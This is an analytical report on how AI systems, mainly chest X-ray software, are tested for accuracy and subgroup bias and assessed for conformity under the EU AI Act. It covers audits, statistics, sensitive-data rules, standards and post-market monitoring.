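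A model can also perform worse on some forms of the condition it detects. A network for hip fractures had an AUC of 0.994 and found 98.1% of 643 fractures. It found 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures, a less common type, and 90.0% of the 38 fractures that the radiologist classed as subtle, which are the ones a doctor is most likely to want help with.

### Underdiagnosis in chest X-rays

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, examined which patients neural networks wrongly classify as healthy from chest X-rays. They trained networks on three American collections, separately and combined, with 707,626 images in total. They kept all of each patient's images in the same split and trained every network five times.

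Only the Boston collection recorded race and insurance. There, the networks more often missed disease in women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. They also missed disease more often in Hispanic women than in white women. The networks raised fewer false alarms in the groups where they missed more disease, which suggests that they tended to label these patients healthy and were not simply less accurate.

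The pattern did not hold in the National Institutes of Health collection, where men and patients over 80 had the highest rates. However, the test set had only 37 "no finding" films from patients over 80. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues left out groups with 15 or fewer members.

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning*, doubt that the study could show what caused the gaps. The study used one threshold for everyone, although disease was more common in some groups than in others. In the Stanford collection, 7% to 9% of women over 40 had no finding, depending on their race, compared with 14% to 21% of younger women. A single threshold will produce unequal error rates in such groups even if disease looks the same in all of them, and developers can correct for this.

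Their second objection, which is harder to resolve, is that if doctors overlook disease in one group, the labels for that group are wrong in both the training and the test data. A network that reproduces the doctors' mistakes may show no gap, while one that correctly finds the overlooked disease scores badly. Programs extracted the study's labels from radiology reports, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had themselves warned that such labels could be biased.

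The measured gaps remain, but the criticism makes their cause uncertain. The X-ray provider should therefore check the quality of the labels in each group before comparing scores, for example by having the panel reread an equal number of films from each group.

### What later audits found

In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) partly avoided the label problem by using films that radiologists had labelled for the purpose. They tested CheXzero, a model trained on X-rays and their reports without separate disease labels. On 666 films from Stanford, it matched or beat three radiologists on average, with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.94 for three conditions. But its rate of missed disease differed more between groups than the radiologists' rate did.

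The paper reports p-values as small as 10⁻²⁰⁶ for these differences, too small for 666 films to produce. The test presumably compared 1,000 random resamples of the same films, and drawing more resamples would shrink the p-value further without adding any patients. If the 666 films have the same racial mix as the full collection, only about 36 show Black patients. The larger Spanish test set of 39,053 films is better evidence for sex and age. In 31 of 48 types of finding, the share of missed cases differed between women and men by more than 5 percentage points. Even in this set, one finding with 163 films in total had a gap of 100 points between two age groups, which suggests that one group was tiny.

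The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a similar audit of the face recognition program that British police use to search their national database of custody photographs. Without a threshold, the program ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. But when the person was not in the database and the match threshold was 0.8, it returned a false match in 0.04% of searches for White people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women. The last figure comes from only 60 women with about ten photographs each, so it is less certain than if every photograph showed a different woman.

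At a threshold of 0.9, there were no false matches in any group, but the program found 98% of the Asian people who were in the database, 91% of the White people and 87% of the Black people. Raising the threshold had removed the inequality in false matches but left one in correct matches. It also had a drawback for the police. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports that forces won permission to use the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

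The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports that trained staff check every match and that the government has bought a replacement. The software's maker told Biometric Update that later versions had much less bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). Only a new test could show whether that is true.

### Choosing groups and collecting enough cases

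Article 10(2)(f), in the amended text that the European Commission publishes, requires providers to examine their data for biases that are likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. The provider can draw up its list of groups from three places:

| Where to look | Groups for the X-ray software |
|---|---|
| Discrimination law | Sex, age, ethnic origin, disability |
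| Risk analysis | Patients under 18, patients lying down |
| Known technical causes | Portable machines, films without a chest drain, small collapses |

It should then add combinations on which the system might perform worse than on each group alone, such as elderly patients imaged on portable machines. Testing every combination is impossible because two sexes, four age bands, two types of machine and five countries make 80 groups, with an average of five collapsed lungs in each.

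For the groups that matter most, the provider needs a minimum number of cases. On the same assumptions as for the whole test set (a true sensitivity of 0.90 and a 10% chance of failure), the numbers are:

| Minimum for the group | Collapsed lungs needed |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 471 |
| 0.80 | 137 |
| 0.75 | 68 |

Few providers can find 471 cases for every group, so a somewhat lower minimum for the confidence bound may be reasonable if the provider justifies it. Even a minimum of 0.80 would require the software to find at least 119 of 137 cases, a measured sensitivity of 0.87. To reach 137, the provider would need 77 more cases of collapsed lung from portable machines. It can oversample these cases if it reweights the overall average.

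If a group remains too small, the report should give the count and call the result inconclusive. Leaving the group out, as researchers often do, would hide the lack of evidence from the hospitals. Under Article 13(3)(b), hospitals must receive results for specific groups where appropriate.

### Why "no significant difference" proves little

Suppose the test set includes 20 collapsed lungs in patients with severe curvature of the spine, and the software finds 16 of them, compared with 344 of the other 380. The difference in sensitivity, 0.80 compared with 0.91, is not statistically significant. But the 95% confidence interval for the 20 patients runs from 0.58 to 0.92, so the software may be missing two in five. With so few cases, a significance test will detect only the largest failures, and the provider could pass more easily by collecting less data.

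A test with small subgroups can miss a large difference between them. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), volunteers walked past police cameras that compared faces with a watchlist. At a threshold of 55, the program recognised 94% of Black men and 86% of White men on the list, and the laboratory found no significant difference. The volunteers included 51 Black men and 86 White men. If each volunteer counts as one observation, the 95% confidence interval for the 8-point gap runs from about −2 to 18 percentage points, so the data do not rule out a large difference.

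False alerts were even rarer. Only three volunteers triggered one, too few to compare subgroups, and the laboratory judged the system equitable at that threshold. At a threshold of 50, false alerts were more common and the differences between subgroups were significant, and the laboratory judged the system not equitable with a watchlist of 18,000.

The low overall rate of false alerts supports the verdict at 55 better than the lack of significance does. With that watchlist, the rate was about one in 5,700 passers-by, well below the limit of one in 1,000 that police guidance suggests. The laboratory accepts a difference between groups if its consequences for the people affected are negligible. A provider that argues this way should set a limit on the gap in advance and check that the whole interval falls within it, as for the drop on noisy films.

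### Testing many groups at once

With twenty groups and a 5% risk of error in each test, at least one group would appear weak by chance 64% of the time if the tests were independent. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, leaving 0.25% for each. This widens the interval for portable machines from 0.61–0.83 to 0.54–0.87.

The provider has to prove that the group meets the 0.85 minimum, and a lower bound of 0.54 is far too low for that, even though the interval now includes 0.85 and so doesn't prove a failure. The correction helps when developers search many groups for weaknesses and want to avoid chasing chance results. It is unnecessary when the provider claims that every group on its list meets its minimum. A product with one bad group can get through only if that group passes by luck, and the risk of this stays at 2.5% however many other groups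 there are.

Such a strict rule can fail good products. If software has a 90% chance of passing in each of ten groups, and the results are independent, it has only a 35% chance of passing in all ten. A sensible plan is to set a formal pass mark for a few groups where failure would do the most harm and report the results for the others with their intervals.

### Searching for unknown weak groups

A list made in advance can't include a group that nobody has thought of. Nor do the recorded attributes always help, because clinically important failures may not follow the labels that developers have to hand, as *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to search. Experts can list and label more subtypes of the disease, or a radiologist can look through the errors for a pattern, as happened with the drains. A program can also search for groups automatically,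 which researchers now call slice discovery:

1. Run the model on labelled films and save its internal features, the numbers it computes just before its final answer.
2. Group the films of collapsed lungs with similar features, using a clustering program.
3. Compare the error rates of the groups.
4. Ask a radiologist what the films in the worst group have in common.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried this on the collapsed-lung X-rays. A drain was visible in 17% of the films in the group with many errors and 84% in the group with few, so a radiologist would have had a good chance of spotting the difference. On X-rays of bones, the same method failed to separate the known subtypes. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) gives a possible reason. Training tends to make networks ignore irrelevant variation, such as differences in image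 acquisition, so their internal features may not contain the information needed to find a group defined by such variation.

A group discovered by searching is only a suspected weakness, because a search through many clusters will always turn up one that looks bad. The provider should search on validation data, define the group in terms a radiologist can apply without seeing the software's answers (such as "no chest drain visible" rather than "cluster 7"), and then test the software on that group in fresh films.

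### When equal scores are not good enough

Groups, like hospitals, can have equal scores because the software does badly in all of them. A provider can also equalise scores by making the software worse for the group it serves best. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues note that some methods equalise error rates this way, by adding random errors, and question whether doing so is ethical.

Equal results on one measure can also hide unequal results on another. If the software has the same sensitivity and specificity for young and old patients, but collapsed lungs are rarer among the young, a smaller share of the alarms for the young will be correct. When a condition is more common in one group, an imperfect classifier can't give both groups the same rate of missed cases, the same rate of false alarms and the same share of correct alarms, however it is adjusted. The provider therefore has to prioritize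 one measure, which for the X-ray software is sensitivity.

### Article 4a and sensitive data

To compare groups, the provider has to know who belongs to each one. Data on machine type, age and sex raise few special legal problems. But data on ethnic origin, religion, sexual orientation and health, including most information about disability, belong to the special categories of personal data, which EU law forbids anyone to process unless a specific exception applies.

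The AI Act originally provided an exception for bias testing in Article 10(5). In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council replaced it with Article 4a. Providers of high-risk systems "may exceptionally" process these data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, if they meet six conditions on top of ordinary data protection law:

- (a) Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
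- (b) The provider limits re-use by technical means and applies state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation.
- (c) Only authorised people have access, and the provider controls and documents it.
- (d) No other party receives the data or has access to them.
- (e) The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- (f) Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

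Condition (d) of Article 4a bars access by other parties, yet a notified body may need full access to the test data, and the Article does not specify how the two rules fit together. Condition (e) may require the provider to delete ethnic labels that it would need to test the next version or to answer an authority's questions. The provider can keep the number of cases and errors in each group if the groups are large enough that nobody can be identified. But a later reader could not use those counts to check whether the provider had assigned people to the right groups.

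Under the same conditions, Article 4a now also lets organisations that deploy high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other AI, process sensitive data to look for bias, but does not oblige them to. Providers of high-risk systems can already use the permission, because the legislators wanted them to be able to prepare before their own duties begin.

### The objections

The EU's data protection authorities were concerned about extending this exception to new users. According to the National Law Review, their joint opinion of January 2026 recommended that such processing remain strictly necessary, with a clearly limited scope and robust safeguards. The final text keeps the words "strictly necessary" and applies all six conditions to the new users. The exception's scope is still very wide, since it covers any AI system whose bias is likely to cause one of the listed harms.

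The European Disability Forum (EDF, 2026), which represents people whom bias testing should protect, objected to the proposal. It wanted stronger duties to find and correct bias, and argued that the proposal instead made it easier to process data about groups who already face discrimination. This is a fair description for those newly allowed to process such data, since they gain no duty to find or correct bias. But Article 10 still requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias and act on what they find.

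Both objections reflect a conflict between data protection law and non-discrimination law. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) examined this conflict under the old Article 10(5). A ban on collecting ethnic data protects people from its misuse, but it also prevents a provider from learning that its software works badly for them. IAPP's *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR* notes that having the data doesn't guarantee a fair system.

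The exception seems justified for high-risk systems when a provider has a concrete reason to suspect a gap and enough cases to measure it. Collecting the ethnic origin of 20 patients would put their privacy at risk, and the provider would learn almost nothing. Disability is even harder to test for, because it covers many different conditions, most of them rare in any test set. A provider may learn more by asking disabled people how the system could fail them and then collecting cases to test those failures.

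## Writing and judging the test report

A notified body that assesses the X-ray software took no part in the tests, so it has to judge them from the provider's report, as does an authority that opens the file three years later. The report therefore needs enough detail for an outsider to repeat the calculations and perhaps reach a different verdict.

The report is longer because there is no European standard on accuracy or robustness, and Annex IV requires a provider that has not applied harmonised standards to include "a detailed description of the solutions adopted". *TechOps*, by Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, offers open-source templates for the technical documentation, because existing templates did not cover both a system's whole lifecycle and the Act's requirements.

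### What to put in the report

| Part | Entry for the X-ray software | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The full claim, the version number and a hash of the program files | Whether the provider tested the version it sells |
| Data | Hospitals, dates, machines, who labelled the films and how | Whether the films match the conditions of use |
| Split rule | No patient in both development and test data | Whether patients overlap |
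| Access log | Every run, with the date, version, person and what they learned | Whether this was the first attempt |
| Limits | Metrics, minimums, confidence level and formula, with the date | Whether the rule is older than the result |
| Results | Counts and intervals overall, by hospital and by subgroup | Whether the average hides a weak group |
| Shifted and corrupted tests | Results for unfamiliar hospitals and for each fault and level | How far performance falls outside ordinary conditions |
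| Known failures | Conditions with poor results, and conditions not tested | Whether the instructions mention them |
| Excluded cases | Number, reason and known diagnosis | Whether the provider left out difficult films |

Percentages alone are not enough. A sensitivity of 90% could mean that the software found 36 of 40 collapsed lungs at each of the ten hospitals, or that it found all 40 at eight hospitals and only 20 of 40 at each of the other two. The most useful attachment is a file with one row per film, giving a coded patient number, the hospital, the machine, the label and the software's output. An assessor can use it to recalculate every score in the report and calculate others that the provider left out.

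Exclusions can raise a score without anyone noticing. Suppose the hospitals sent 8,300 films and the provider excluded 300 as unreadable, including 25 that showed a collapse according to hospital records. Counting all 25 as missed would lower the software's sensitivity to 360/425, or 0.847, just below the minimum. The provider should report this worst case next to the main result, and state who excluded the films and whether that person had seen the software's answers.

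### Judging the X-ray file

The first page of the X-ray file gives a sensitivity of 0.90, with a lower bound of 0.867, and a specificity of 0.90. Both results meet the provider's limits, so an assessor who read only that page would pass the software.

A careful assessor first checks whether the test was valid, because leakage or repeated use of the test set would make every other figure unreliable. Suppose that no patient is in both the training and test data, the log shows a single run of version 1.0, and the provider dated its test plan before that run. The assessor then recalculates sensitivity from the file of results for individual films.

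| Calculation | Collapsed lungs found | 95% interval | Lower bound above 0.85? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All films, treated as independent | 360 of 400 | 0.87 to 0.93 | Yes |
| All films, allowing for clustering | 360 of 400 | 0.84 to 0.94 | No |
| Portable machines | 44 of 60 | 0.61 to 0.83 | No |
| Fixed machines, allowing for clustering | 316 of 340 | 0.87 to 0.96 | Yes |

The provider's plan treated the 400 cases as independent, although they came from only ten hospitals. The provider passed using a formula it had chosen in advance, as it should have, but choosing the formula early did not make it suitable for these cases.

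A better objection is that nobody knows the exact correlation between cases from the same hospital. The calculation assumes 0.05, and at 0.02 the software would pass. But the provider has to demonstrate conformity, so the uncertainty counts against it. The assessor should record that the provider has not proved its claim, which is milder than finding the software inadequate.

The result for portable machines is clearer because the claim explicitly includes them and the whole interval is below 0.85. Allowing for clustering would raise the upper limit only to 0.84.

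Notified bodies for medical devices and other regulated products, which will judge these test reports, must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The European Parliament and Council set this deadline in the 2026 amendment.

### How the provider can respond

**More data** could solve the clustering problem. If the provider added ten hospitals with 40 cases each and sensitivity stayed at 0.90, the lower bound would rise to 0.859. Because this is a second attempt, z should be 2.24 instead of 1.96, which lowers the bound to 0.852, still a narrow pass. The provider may combine the old and new films only if it has not changed the software in between.

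More test cases are very unlikely to help with portable machines. Even if the provider could justify a lower minimum of 0.80 for this group and collected 77 more cases, the software would have to find 75 of them to pass, and it found only 44 of the first 60.

**A narrower intended purpose.** If the provider limits the software to fixed machines, the lower bound is 0.87, which passes even with clustering. However, the provider would be choosing this limit after seeing the results, and providers that could drop any weak group could get many poor products through. If the provider had considered two possible claims, z would rise to 2.24 and the bound would fall to 0.861. With ten, z would be 2.81 and the bound 0.838, which fails. The assessor should ask how many restrictions the provider considered. Here the restriction seems defensible, because machine type was on the provider's list of conditions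 before the test.

Since hospitals may ignore a restriction in the instructions, the provider should also build it into the software. X-ray files normally record which machine took the image, so the software could reject images from portable machines and display the reason.

The provider could redesign the system by training it on more films from portable machines, or by setting a lower alarm threshold for those films and accepting more false alarms. Either change creates a new version, which needs a full test on fresh films because performance on films from fixed machines may also have changed.

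The notified body should refuse the application as it stands, because the evidence contradicts the claim about portable machines. If the provider applied again for fixed machines only and blocked films from portable machines, it would have a good case. The provider has to propose this change itself, because the Act does not allow notified bodies to consult on the systems they assess.

### When a warning is not enough

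The provider might prefer to keep its claim and warn hospitals that the software finds only 73% of collapsed lungs on portable films. Article 9 lists informing users as the last measure, after reducing the risk through design and controlling the risk that remains.

A warning can help if users can recognise the situation it describes and act on it. Staff know when they are using a portable machine, so the hospital could have a radiologist read those films sooner. A warning that the software misses small collapses is much less useful. Staff can't tell whether an unflagged film shows a small collapse until someone reads it, and the hospital bought the software to help decide which films to read first.

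A warning in the test report cannot fix some defects. If test patients were also in the training data, or if the provider picked the best of fifty versions using the test films, the true sensitivity is unknown. A hospital warned that the score "may be too high" still would not know how many cases to expect the software to miss. If the provider never tested a condition within the intended purpose, disclosing the gap does not replace the missing evidence.

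A warning also goes to the organisation that uses the system, but the system's errors may harm someone else. A job applicant whom a recruitment tool wrongly ranks low will probably never see the tool's instructions. Warning the employer that the tool discriminates would not make the discrimination lawful.

### The accuracy that the provider declares

The provider also has to turn its test results into the statement of expected accuracy for the instructions for use. For the version limited to fixed machines, it might write:

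> At ten hospitals in five countries, version 1.0 found 316 of 340 collapsed lungs on films from fixed machines (93%; 95% interval 87% to 96%). Sensitivity at your hospital may differ from this average by six percentage points or more. If 1% of your films show a collapse, about one alarm in twelve will be correct. The software rejects films from portable machines, on which it found only 44 of 60 collapses in testing.

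The alarm figure assumes that specificity on fixed machines is also 0.90. The six points are the standard deviation between hospitals that a correlation of 0.05 implies.

Even if the provider cautiously declared only the lower bound, 87%, performance at some hospitals could still be lower, because the bound is on the average across hospitals. With the fuller statement, a hospital can compare the results of its own silent trial with what the provider led it to expect.

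### The state of the standards

Standards should eventually settle some of the questions that this assessor had to answer alone. The European Commission has asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for standards in ten areas, including data quality, accuracy and robustness. The organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026.

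CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the exceptional steps they took in October 2025 to speed up the work. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If a draft did well in public consultation, it could skip the final vote, and the drafters would deal with any comments in the next version. The two organisations aimed to have the standards ready by the end of 2026.

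| Standard | Subject | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286:2026 | Quality management | Published, with legal effect since October 2026 |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Project began in August 2026 |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | Project began in August 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | Draft opened for comment in October 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of data sets | Under development in July 2026 |
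| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | Under development in July 2026 |

The entries for July come from Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg data sheet. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026 and that it took legal effect on 14 October, when the EU's Official Journal published the Commission's decision on it.

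Providers should be careful with the number prEN 18229-2. It originally referred to a joint standard on accuracy and robustness, which AESIA, in its guide, expected to become the main reference. DIN still lists it under that title, but the summary now describes a standard on transparency. Accuracy and robustness have been separate standards projects since 4 August 2026.

The timetable for the accuracy standard is tight. CEN and CENELEC were about to open the quality management draft for consultation in October 2025, and that standard took legal effect a year later. If the accuracy standard takes as long, its consultation would have to start by about December 2026 for the standard to be ready when the rules first apply to Annex III systems.

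The bias draft is further along. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means* (Napolitano, 2026) describes its contents. Providers would identify the groups at risk, starting from those in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, then choose and justify a metric for each risk and set their tolerances before testing. The provider would have to show that the system is acceptable, so a small, inconclusive test would not be enough. The draft requires tests of the data and the system's output, but only recommends tests of real-world outcomes. The maker of a recruitment tool would therefore have to check whom the tool recommends, but might not check whom employers then hire.

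In November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

### Presumption of conformity

If a provider follows a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal, the law presumes that its system meets the corresponding requirements. The European Commission explains that the burden of disproving conformity then falls on public authorities. The Commission's *Draft standardisation request for the AI Act* notes that the presumption extends only as far as the standard covers the requirements.

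EN 18286 can therefore help the X-ray provider show that it has a sound quality management system, but the standard creates no presumption that the software's sensitivity is 0.90 or that a minimum of 0.85 is high enough.

The details of the future accuracy standard will therefore matter a great deal. If it allowed providers to treat films from the same hospital as independent, the X-ray software's overall result would pass. An authority that disagreed would then have to prove that the software was not accurate enough, whereas at present the provider has to prove that it is.

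### General or sector-specific standards

Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues argue that general standards leave providers too much to interpret. They propose a layered system in which general standards would set common principles and terms, and standards for each field would identify its risks and suitable methods. Providers could add new methods and share their experience in a common repository, which would keep the standards up to date. Galisai's proposed sector profiles are similar but would also set thresholds.

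The X-ray file supports this approach. If a general standard required the provider to "test relevant devices", the provider could decide that one overall score was enough. A radiology standard could require separate results for portable machines and for patients without a chest drain, and set a minimum number of hospitals.

There are also good arguments for flexibility. CEN and CENELEC published one general standard more than three years after the Commission's first request, and writing one for each sector could take far longer. Developers can optimize for a fixed list of tests, and a system can do well on familiar corruptions without being robust to others. Detailed rules based on today's products might not suit a new design that works differently.

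In 2026, the European Parliament and Council moved some way towards sector standards by requiring the Commission to request standards or similar documents that help providers comply with the AI Act and the relevant product law together. It would be most practical to put rules that apply everywhere, such as keeping patients separate and allowing for clustering, in the general standards. These rules could be written before experts agree on minimum scores. Sector documents could then list the conditions to test and, where experts agree, the minimum scores.

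### When to test again

Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. According to Recital 128, these modifications include any change of intended purpose and any change that may affect compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture.

Some updates don't need new test films. If the provider only moves the software to a new operating system, it can run both versions on stored films and check that all the outputs are identical. Retraining changes the outputs and can make performance worse in unexpected places. If the provider retrains the software to add portable machines to the claim, it needs new test data and a new assessment.

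Small losses can add up over several updates. Suppose the provider allows each version to lose up to 0.02 in sensitivity compared with the one before. Five updates that each lose 0.015 would lower sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.825. Every version should therefore also meet the original minimum.

The scope of the exception for planned changes is unclear. Article 43(4) mentions only systems that continue to learn after sale, but the Act's general definition of substantial modification excludes planned changes to any system. A provider that wants to retrain its software every year should agree its plan with the notified body in advance.

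The technical documentation must also include test reports for planned changes. The future versions do not exist yet, but the provider can test its retraining procedure. It might retrain on films up to 2024 and test on those from 2025, then move both dates forward by a year and repeat. The plan should also require each new version to pass a test on fresh films before release.

The provider of a biometric system must tell the notified body about any intended change that could affect compliance. Under Annex VII, the notified body then decides whether the system needs a new assessment or only a supplement to its certificate. The amended Article 43(3) does not extend this rule to regulated products, so the X-ray provider must follow the Medical Devices Regulation's rules on changes.

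### Monitoring after sale

A system's performance can fall even if its software stays the same. Article 72 therefore requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life and to check that the system still complies, according to a summary by the law firm CMS. The European Parliament and Council removed the Commission's power to impose a template for the monitoring plan. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Under the amended Article 72, makers of medical devices and other regulated products may add the required elements to their existing monitoring plans.

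The X-ray provider could collect 100 confirmed cases of collapsed lung every three months and investigate if the software missed 17 or more. The table shows how often it would miss that many if the cases are independent.

| True sensitivity | Chance of an investigation in each period |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2% |
| 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.80 | 81% |

The rule would catch a large drop quickly but could take several periods to detect a small one. It would also take a lot of radiologists' time, because at a prevalence of 1% they would have to read about 10,000 films, flagged or not, to find 100 collapses. The provider could rely on the hospitals' original reports most of the time and have a panel read a random sample.

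### What the FDA asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives medical device makers more specific advice on test data than the AI Act does. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends test data that are independent of the development data and represent the intended patients. It also recommends reporting measures of uncertainty and results by subgroup.

Older FDA guidance on software that marks suspicious areas in radiology images addresses repeated use of a test set. It suggests drawing cases at random from a growing collection, retiring old ones and limiting how often a company uses each case. Developers should learn only the overall results, and the company should log each access. If a company reuses cases, the FDA wants separate results for the reused and the new ones. European standards could adopt most of this advice with little change.

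The FDA can also approve a predetermined change control plan, in which a company describes the changes it plans to make, how it will test them and what risks they bring. The company can then make those changes without a new application. Such plans can cover ordinary retraining as well as continuous learning, so American companies have a clearer answer to the question that Article 43(4) leaves open.

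The FDA does not always apply a stricter standard than the pass rule for the X-ray software, and it did not when it authorised the first autonomous system for diabetic eye disease. Its medical device rules also offer no guidance to makers of exam-grading or recruitment tools.

### When only the provider judges the report

Under self-assessment, which applies to most Annex III systems, a provider that overlooked clustering or a weak subgroup could approve its own file and start selling the system. Napolitano adds that the people affected have no right to know in advance which fairness measure a provider chose or what differences it considers acceptable. The draft standard on bias would not change this, because only the provider and the authorities would see the results.

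Napolitano's main example is Facebook's delivery of job advertisements. The case came to light because an outside campaign group, Global Witness, ran its own test. It found that in France, women made up 93% of the people who saw an advertisement for preschool teachers and 6% of those who saw one for mechanics. The French equality regulator ruled in October 2025 that the system was discriminatory, but Meta, which owns Facebook, rejected the finding.

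Defenders of self-assessment can reply that authorities may inspect a system later. Under Article 74(12), whose text the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, market surveillance authorities get full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data where they need it for their work. An inspector could find patients who appear in both data sets, recalculate the intervals and notice missing groups. The prospect of inspection also gives providers a reason to be careful. Requiring outside assessment of every Annex III system would be slow and expensive while there are few notified bodies.

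But an inspection comes after the system has affected people, and an authority needs a reason to inspect one product among many. The authority also can't easily detect tests that the provider never recorded, so a provider could try fifty versions, log only the last, and have a file that looks perfect.

Before running the test, the provider could have an independent service put an electronic time stamp on its test plan and on hashes of the software and test data. This would help a little, because an inspector could confirm that the limits in the plan predated the recorded result, but could not rule out earlier attempts. To rule those out, someone outside the company has to hold the test data. The case for requiring this is strongest for systems such as recruitment tools, because rejected applicants rarely learn enough to suspect an error and complain.
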